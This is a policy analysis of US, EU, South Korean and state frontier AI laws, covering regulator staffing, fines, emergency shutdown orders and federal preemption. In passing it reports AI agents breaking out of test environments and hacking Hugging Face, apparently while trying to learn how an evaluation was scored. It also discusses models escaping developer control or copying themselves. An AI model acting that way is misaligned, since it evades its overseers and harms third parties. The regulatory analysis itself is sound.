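The SAFE AI Act would give federal officials a larger role. The outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office combines safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency with "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs argued that companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, argued more mildly that developers should show they have done the necessary work before a model goes into wide use.

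Under the FRONTIER Act, the government mostly reads documents that developers and IVOs send it. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to check models against federal standards. This resembles nuclear regulation, in which federal inspectors have long been based at each power plant. An evaluator on site can see a test being skipped or hear that engineers are worried, and a quarterly summary might never mention either.

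Evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its point of view, which is why nuclear inspectors have to move on after several years. The government would also need many more experts. Eight evaluators at each of six developers would be 48 people, in addition to those who write the standards or review incidents.

This makes the bill's 18-month delay somewhat easier to justify. If the law passed on 1 July 2027, most of it would not take effect until January 2029, but a supervisor with no staff could do little in the first few months anyway. Congress could start the simple duties, such as incident reporting, almost immediately and keep the longer delay only for the evaluators and their standards.

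### Staff, budgets and pay

Figures from 2024 and 2025 give a rough idea of governments' capacity, though some have probably changed since. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office employed over 125 people, but they also worked on innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act, so the number who could examine a frontier model was much smaller. In the US, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

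The UK institute's budget was close to $90 million, so the $100 million in the June draft would have funded CAISI at a similar level. But an authorisation only limits what Congress may later provide. The budget committees still have to grant the money each year, and they can give less or nothing.

A strict law can be weak in practice if the agency enforcing it has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers release them if CAISI misses its deadline. If five developers each released a major model every two months, and each evaluation took one team four weeks, CAISI would need three full teams to do the 120 weeks of work each year. With only one team, more than half of the 30 models would be released without a finished evaluation.

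The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market. It seems right that they would be more independent of the companies. Their speed depends on whether the government can hire people to do them, and pay is the main obstacle. The normal US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and the UK institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. A frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much, plus shares.

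Some people will accept lower pay because they care about the work or want to influence policy. Raising pay for a few dozen specialists would cost little compared with the damage these laws are meant to prevent, and developers could fund it through fees. The July bill's fee clause is too narrow for this, but Congress could widen it to pay for the whole office.

### Secrets and independence

A regulator needs classified information to judge some of the worst risks. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, for example, requires knowing which details are secret. CAISI has worked with the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories on such tests, and the UK institute works with Britain's security services. The EU's AI Office is at a disadvantage because member states remain responsible for national security and can choose what to share with it.

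H.R. 9363 refers to the legal definition of the intelligence community, which suggests that its sponsors expect the new centre to work with those agencies. The July FRONTIER Act does not arrange security clearances for the Under Secretary's staff. Clearances can take many months, so a newly hired biologist might spend much of the first year unable to read the most relevant evidence.

In practice, the intelligence side of the US government already leads on frontier AI, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds asked Clayton and Kratsios for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. Clayton's position gives him the access to secrets that the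 job requires. But intelligence agencies publish little, and the next president can end the task force because a president created it.

None of the current bodies is truly independent of politicians, as the pause in CAISI's public reports showed. A regulator with its own statute, a fixed budget and a duty to publish its findings would be harder to silence. Some political control is still reasonable, because these bodies deal with national security and one of the largest industries in the world. Voters should also be able to hold someone responsible for the result.

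Keeping the regulator independent of industry is also difficult because there are so few frontier developers. An official who leaves and wants to stay in the field will probably apply to a company they supervised. US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and limits senior officials' contact with their old agency for a year or more after leaving. Congress could add a longer ban on taking a job with a supervised developer, but this would make it even harder to recruit people who are already giving up a much larger salary.

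## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules, and when may a government stop a model?

Governments fine developers for breaking rules, but they stop models for being dangerous. A company may publish its safety framework late and still have a harmless model, or file every report on time and have a model that officials want to shut down immediately.

### Fines under the FRONTIER Act

The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks a duty in section 4, for example by skipping a test that its own safety framework requires. Each day counts as a new violation. The same maximum applies to very large developers that break the main rules on outside verification, such as the duty to let an IVO talk to staff.

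The penalty for failing to register is a flat $10,000 a day, so a company that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $3.65 million. Section 4 also makes registration a duty, so the government could argue for the general $1 million rate, but a court would more likely apply the rate specific to registration.

The bill gives judges no criteria for setting a penalty below the maximum and doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped the same test on five models for 30 days, the maximum could be $30 million or $150 million, depending on whether each model counts as a separate violation.

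The bill's list of subsections that carry fines for very large developers also leaves out two duties, to keep assessment records for five years and to show officials the unredacted report. A court could order a developer to hand over the report, but apparently couldn't fine it under that section for refusing. The list does include the subsection on how states opt in to receive reports, which a developer can't violate, so the sponsors may have cited the wrong subsection letter.

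Only governments can sue a developer under the bill. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports can ask a court to fine the developer and order it to comply. A state must normally notify federal officials before it sues. If the federal government then sues over the same violations, the state's case pauses and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

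This prevents two governments from both fining a company for the same breach. But an administration that wanted to protect a developer could probably end the state's case by filing its own suit and settling it for a small sum. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

The bill creates no right for customers, employees or people injured by a model to sue its developer, so they would have to rely on other laws.

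Trahan's November revision may widen the penalties, since Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes it as adding civil penalties for near misses. Fining a company for the near miss itself would be a mistake, because it would give the company a strong reason to hide the incident. A fine for failing to report a near miss makes more sense and is probably what the sponsors intend.

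### Fines in the EU, South Korea and Australia

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a Commission demand to restrict its model. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

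The Commission sets the fine itself, without suing. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and later appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The duties on these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

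In South Korea, if a developer neglects its frontier safety duties, the science ministry must first investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. If the developer disobeys, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The grace period postpones these fines until late January 2027 at the earliest.

Australia's government has promised mandatory rules but has not announced a maximum fine. Its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, may be a guide. Courts can fine platforms that break it up to about A$50 million (a little over US$30 million).

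### The same 30-day breach under each law

The table compares the maximum fines for a hypothetical company with $40 billion in yearly revenue that promised to test its models for help with biological weapons but skipped the tests for 30 days. It treats the lapse as a single continuing violation. It also shows the maximum fines for staying unregistered or defying an order for the same period. The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran that generally covers systems that took over $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

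| Law or bill | Basis | Maximum after 30 days | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.075% |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | $300,000 | 0.00075% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $300 million | 0.75% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $2 million a day | $60 million | 0.15% |
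| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | $20 million a day | $600 million | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, after an ignored order | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 0.00005% |
| Australia's plan | Not announced | Unknown | Unknown |

The company earns $30 million in about six and a half hours, and the South Korean maximum fine in about 16 seconds. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last 1,200 days for the maximum fine to match the EU's.

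For a small company, the US maximum can instead be higher than the EU's. Birch, the invented laboratory with $10 million in revenue over three years, would face a maximum penalty of $30 million in the US for a 30-day breach of its reporting duties, and €15 million in the EU. Birch has billions from investors, so it could pay either.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue, although the law allows up to 4%. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, a similar share would be about $400 million, still far above the American maximum.

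Whether $30 million is enough depends on what a company gains by breaking the rules. If skipping a month of tests let it release a model a month earlier, and the model earned a profit of $5 million a day, the company would gain $150 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep $120 million after paying the fine. A court order to comply would limit how long it could continue, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Still, Congress could tie the maximum to revenue, as the EU does, by making it the higher of $1 million a day or a percentage of revenue.

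### What existing law already reaches

Governments have pursued developers without waiting for a frontier law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, would not fine a developer for what California alleges, because weak safeguards alone would not violate it. A win for California could therefore lead developers to take more precautions than the bill requires. But the case may take years, and a judge would have to decide what counted as reasonable care in July 2026, when even the leading companies were still learning how such agents behave.

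Criminal law is less helpful because computer crime statutes generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation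 could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

A false safety claim is the easiest case for the FTC. If a company told customers that it tested every model for dangerous cyber capabilities but hadn't, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive. An unfairness case is harder, because the agency must show that consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The theft of another company's files may not count as an injury to consumers.

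The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 privacy order. A penalty that large is a much more serious threat than $1 million a day, but a company faces it only after a second violation.

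### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and explain the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto the decision.

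If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them in a technical assessment before the finding. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who never did could stop a model without a technical assessment. Congress should probably require publication.

An order can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could leave a model available to hospitals but stop the developer from offering it for security research, or allow its use only with a particular safeguard. The order must also state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

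The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires the full finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

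If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing on the last permitted day, the deadlines would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| By 4 March | Congress receives a copy |
| 11 March | The developer asks for a hearing |
| By 10 April | The Secretary holds the hearing and rules |
| Before 15 April | The Secretary issues a final order, or the provisional order lapses |
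| Mid-July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that asked for the hearing on 2 March would get a ruling by 1 April. A provisional order also ends seven days after the ruling, so this one would end by 8 April unless a final order replaced it.

The Secretary can't prolong a provisional order by delaying the hearing. If the developer has asked for one in time, the Secretary can't issue a final order without ruling on it, and the 45 days keep running. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

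At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. In federal contracting, where agencies apply this standard when suspending suppliers suspected of fraud, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not."

The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order, even if it is secret. If the evidence came from a spy in a terrorist group, officials would have to share it with the company or justify the order without it. Letting a lawyer with a security clearance review the evidence on the company's behalf would avoid that choice.

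The hearing is not very independent, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, reviews the Secretary's own decision. A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, except by claiming that section 8 or the Secretary's position under the bill is unconstitutional.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide whether it is arbitrary or capricious, the judge looks at whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, and may still have to uphold the order even if he or she would have decided differently. Either side can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

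A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer cannot avoid it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly work with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights or someone who stole them. For an open-weight model, an order could therefore stop the developer's service and future releases, but would do little about existing copies.

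### The only federal route

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. If an agency used another law for this purpose, its order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

The clause seems to respond to cases like the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, although the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan doesn't mention them. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The department sent the letter after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards.

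The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued soon afterwards that the incident showed why the government needs a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to address such risks. LawAI thought the June discussion draft was the best attempt yet at a federal framework but should not pass as written, partly because its federal powers were too weak.

Section 8 probably wouldn't have prevented the June episode. The clause applies only when officials rely, at least in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the department cited a national security concern instead. It could do so again and avoid the written finding, the hearing and the 45-day limit.

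Oddly, the government would therefore need to follow more procedure to stop a model that might kill thousands of people than to stop one with a lesser flaw. A court could question the government's stated reason, but only if the developer had evidence that the real reason was catastrophic risk. Congress could fix this by applying the clause to any federal order that stops a frontier model because of its capabilities.

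### Other ways to stop a model

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed a Politico report that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026) describes a test that uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act and requires an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

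The main difference from section 8 is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension. The bill would also bar every other agency from suspending a model. Outside evaluators from a Commerce registry would report imminent threats to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

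An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible", but the company has an obvious interest, since the bill would regulate it and the June controls affected its own models. Going to a judge first still has merit, because federal judges have life tenure and the president cannot dismiss them. It can also be quick, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. However, the judge would have to assess a technical danger very quickly, and the government or the company would have most of the expertise.

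The table compares these approaches with the main alternatives.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent threat above the casualty or damage threshold |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" |
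| EU AI Act | European Commission | That a restriction, withdrawal or recall is necessary and appropriate |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | A violation of the Act |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency |

The wording for the SAFE AI Act comes from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, which calls the power "targeted". A "serious" danger could involve far fewer than 50 casualties, so officials could act against smaller threats than under section 8. But the danger must be immediate, so they might not be able to act earlier. The Bureau of AI article criticizes both this standard and California's "emergency" standard for not specifying what evidence would meet them.

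Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission act without waiting for an emergency. It can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so, it can open talks with the company and make the company's promises binding. A full evaluation and talks could take months, however. The power covers the European market, so a developer could probably continue to use the model inside its American offices.

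California's recommendations of 18 November combine an immediate shutdown power with a limit set in advance. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Officials could enforce a cap by showing that a company had exceeded it, without having to predict a catastrophe. Deciding where to set the cap is hard because AI already does much of the work at leading laboratories and the human share is difficult to measure. According to the Bureau of AI, the governor-elect has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

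### When is a danger imminent?

The test in section 8 may be looser than its sponsors intended. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, the test requires the chance to exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

If courts accepted that reading, the Secretary could stop any frontier model that carried a material chance of catastrophe, which might include several of the leading ones. A developer would argue that the disaster itself has to be close, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing. It could cite the rule that lets the Secretary skip the warning when "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time for it, which would make little sense if every existing risk were equally imminent. A court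 might accept either reading, so the sponsors should decide which they mean.

The stricter reading would often make an order useless. Suppose a model explains to a terrorist group in March how to make a pathogen more contagious, and the group spends six months growing it. The attack becomes imminent in September, but by then the group no longer needs the model. Similarly, if a model copies itself to other computers, an order to its developer may do nothing once the copies are running. The best time to act against either danger is when testers first find that the model has the ability, but at that point nobody can show that harm is imminent.

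*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July text, makes the related criticism that the government can "still only act on large events", even though three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Under that text, for example, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. But to restrict the agents, the Secretary would have needed to show a material chance that they would go on to cause a catastrophe on the scale the bill requires. On the stricter reading, this would have been hard to show, because the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

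A government has good reason to act on fairly weak evidence when the possible harm is very large. The company with $40 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $4.9 billion from a 45-day suspension if all its revenue came from the suspended model. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the suspension would be justified if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.5 percentage points. Counting customers' losses would raise that threshold, but not to anywhere near 50%. The "adequate evidence" standard is therefore more sensible than a requirement to prove that disaster is likely.

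But the power to act on weak evidence also lets the Secretary act on a pretext. The president, who can dismiss the Secretary at will, could push for action against a developer that had criticised the president, refused a military contract or competed with a company owned by the president's friends. Even the threat of a 45-day suspension just before a share offering could make a company give way. The exception for constitutional claims may not help, since it covers challenges to the law or the Secretary's position and might not cover a claim that a particular order was revenge.

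The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory attitudes to regulation and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. It called the restriction on foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 "chaotic".

Requiring stronger evidence for longer and broader orders might work better. The Secretary could pause a model for seven days on a reasonable belief that it was dangerous, and a judge would have to approve anything longer. At the revenue above, a company would lose about $770 million in a wrongful seven-day pause, much less than in a 45-day one. The judge would also see the evidence while the Secretary's reasons were still fresh and easy to test.

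A law could require even less proof for small restrictions. Section 8 lets the Secretary impose a single safeguard but requires the same finding as for a complete shutdown. After the Hugging Face attack, an order to keep OpenAI's test agents off the internet until the company repaired their isolation would have been a small burden and hard to exploit politically. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revision could serve this purpose if officials can use them to require a specific fix without first showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

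Political favour can also lead a Secretary to leave a dangerous model alone. Under the July bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, even after an IVO has referred a model as an imminent danger. The Secretary also doesn't have to answer the IVO or tell Congress about the referral. Requiring a written decision within three days, with a copy to Congress, would make it much harder for the Secretary to quietly ignore a warning.

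## Should a national law override stricter local laws?

Congress has tried repeatedly since 2025 to override state AI laws, but members of both parties have helped block the attempts. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and senators then tied the ban to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that states with AI laws could lose access to a new $500 million fund and probably to the whole $42.5 billion programme. Senator Blackburn cosponsored a five-year compromise but then turned against it, saying that until Congress protects children and privacy online, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, Republican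 leaders tried again to override state laws through the annual defence bill, but failed.

The question divides both parties. Many Republicans want one national market for AI, but others defend the powers of the states or support particular state laws, especially those on children. Most Democrats want strict rules, but some would accept preemption if that is what it takes to get any federal law through Congress. AI companies want preemption more than anything else from Congress, so sponsors who need industry support have little else to offer.

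### The three state laws

The laws most at risk of being overridden are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; whistleblower protection |
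| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Audits by third parties |

New York's fines can also reach $3 million for a repeated violation, while California's stop at $1 million.

State AI laws differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, partly because New York rewrote its law to match California's. California's emergency services office can also accept a federal incident report in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. But the laws could easily diverge again. California's governor has proposed standards for all AI companies and an emergency shutdown power, and New York has no counterpart to either.

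### From a broad ban to a federal floor

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asked for the broadest preemption and offered no federal safety duties in return. It would replace state laws that impose "undue burdens" with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its position on frontier models is that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, offered the states more. According to DLA Piper, it would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, and whistleblowers would have gained federal protection.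 The duties on frameworks, reports and audits would also have expired after three years, so both they and the block on state laws would have lapsed unless Congress renewed them.

The ban covered much more than catastrophic risk. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, the ban would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The document called the three frontier laws "federalized" but did not explain how that differed from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version.

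That version would also have covered fewer companies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft added a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer. The hypothetical lab Birch, which has a frontier model but almost no sales, would probably not have been covered.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". The group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Bullock (2026) praised much of the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

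The sponsors then spent seven weeks rewriting it. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in only three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reporting safety incidents to government

States keep control over their own use of AI, along with laws that protect minors, laws that regulate deployers and users, and laws that do not target AI developers. California's law on training data would probably survive, because its purpose is not to reduce catastrophic risk.

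The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, also praised the narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that section 9, which has no expiry date, would be "permanently tying the hands of states".

The latest federal proposals, including Trahan's November revision, set a floor instead. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, emphasises that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Even with a floor, the federal rule would prevail if a developer could not obey both it and a state rule.

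### Gaps in section 9

Section 9 is narrower than the June ban, but in several ways it covers more than the federal duties meant to replace the state laws.

The biggest gap is in which companies the FRONTIER Act covers. Its duties apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations, but Section 9, which limits state laws, uses a broader definition that includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Alder, an invented company whose best model took 6×10^25 operations, would therefore have no federal duties, and no state could require it to publish a safety framework.

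This matters because the compute threshold may already be too high. If California's coming review of its definitions found that models trained with 5×10^25 operations were dangerous, section 9 would bar the legislature from extending the state's reporting duties to them. Only Congress could fix this, since the Under Secretary may not lower the federal threshold. Adding one sentence to limit section 9 to developers that the federal law covers would solve the problem.

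Section 9 would also take effect too early. It has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, well before some of the federal duties begin. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, a developer might have no legal duty to publish a framework until July 2028, even though California requires one today. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

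The word "new" is also a problem, because California could argue that SB 53 is not new and therefore survives. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three state laws as targets, and section 9 bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. A court would probably side with the sponsors, but deleting "new" would avoid the lawsuit.

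Section 9 also leaves states one surprisingly strong power, which is to prohibit the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Such a law, like the ban New York abandoned, does not fit any of the three areas, though a court might still strike it down for interfering with the federal scheme. If the law survived, a state could ban dangerous models but could not require developers to get a licence, report on their safety tests, or undergo the audits that would help identify such models.

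Some smaller parts of the state laws would probably remain in force too. For example, California's whistleblower protection regulates how a company treats its staff, and an employee's report is not a report by the developer.

### Would a 24-hour reporting law survive?

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to report any critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 24 hours, even if nobody is in immediate danger. The table shows what would happen to this law under each design.

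| Design | Does the law survive? | How long would the bar last? |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations | Almost certainly not | No end date |
| Great American AI Act draft | Partly | Three years, unless Congress renews it |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | No | No end date |
| Revised FRONTIER provisions and SAFE AI Act | Yes | No bar |

The White House would treat the law as regulation of AI development. The state could reply that an incident involving a released model concerns use, not development, but Congress would probably have overridden the law anyway because it singles out AI developers and adds a burden. The White House recommendations would not have given the state a federal report in its place.

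Under the June draft, whether a state could demand an incident report would depend on when the incident happened. If a model escaped from a test environment before release, the state could not demand a report, because the draft counted everything before deployment as development. If the same model caused an incident after release, the state law would apparently still apply. The sponsors probably did not intend this split, since they expected the federal rules to replace the state frontier laws as a whole. The split would also preserve the less important half of the state law, because some of the most worrying incidents so far have involved models in internal use.

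Section 9 explicitly lists incident reporting, so it would clearly override the 24-hour law. A developer that discovered a loss of control would have 72 hours to file its federal report. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive the report, but the bill sets no deadline for passing it on. If lives were at imminent risk, law enforcement would still be notified within 24 hours.

The state could get some of the information in other ways. A law requiring every company to report cyberattacks within 24 hours would not target AI developers, so section 9 would allow it. The state could also require hospitals and other deployers to report. But neither law would cover a developer that loses control of a model when no attack or customer is involved.

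With a federal floor, the developer would report to the state by Tuesday and to the Commerce Department by Thursday. It could send both offices the same report on Tuesday, so the extra work would be small.

### The case for one national rule

The sponsors mainly argue that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state laws, as Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said when the FRONTIER Act came out. A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California banned a feature that Texas required, the developer would have to build two versions or leave one state. If only California had a strict rule, the developer would probably follow it everywhere, so Californians would in effect set the rule for Texans, who cannot vote there.

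California's legislature accepted part of this argument in SB 53, which bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

But the argument for uniformity is much stronger for design rules, which can be incompatible between states, than for reporting deadlines, which a developer can satisfy by meeting the shortest one. The three state laws mostly require reports, frameworks and audits, so a developer can usually comply with all of them at once.

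There is little direct evidence on what differing state AI laws cost businesses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses around $100 billion a year. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws, which affect only a few businesses, while privacy laws affect businesses of all sizes.

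If a developer needed 20 extra staff for each state law, at $400,000 each, three laws would cost it $24 million a year. That is 0.12% of the roughly $20 billion that the invented company Cedar spends on AI each year, and 50 such laws would take up 2%. Birch spends about $1.3 billion a year, so 50 laws would take up roughly 30% of its budget if they applied to it in full. On these rough figures, cost is a weak argument against the present three laws, but it would become a serious one for smaller laboratories if most states passed their own.

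The national security argument is better, but it mainly justifies limiting what a report to a state contains. A report on how someone stole a model's weights could help the next thief, and sending it to 50 state offices would create 50 more places to steal it from. Some state offices may also have no one with the security clearance to discuss the details. A state could instead receive a short notice within 24 hours, while the technical details go only to federal officials.

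### The case for letting states go further

The strongest evidence for a floor is that California's law has been in force for almost a year, while Congress has not passed any frontier law. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" because they are trying different approaches to AI regulation. For example, if Illinois's audits worked well, Congress could copy them, and if they proved expensive and useless, only one state would have made the mistake.

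States can also fill gaps in a weak federal law faster than Congress can. The FRONTIER Act lets developers release a model despite known risks and sets no minimum security for model weights. In September, groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders about such weaknesses, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for a strong federal floor and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker national standards.

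Even a strict federal law can fail if nobody enforces it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law. But they could enforce only the duties Congress chose, and the federal government could take over their cases.

The usual reply is that states can act quickly and get it wrong. A state legislature with few technical staff could pass a rule that makes models less safe, such as one requiring developers to publish details that help attackers. A federal floor would leave that rule in place unless it conflicted with federal law. This is a real drawback, but courts, governors and later amendments can limit the harm, and New York amended its law before it took effect. A bad national ceiling would be harder to escape because no state could try anything else.

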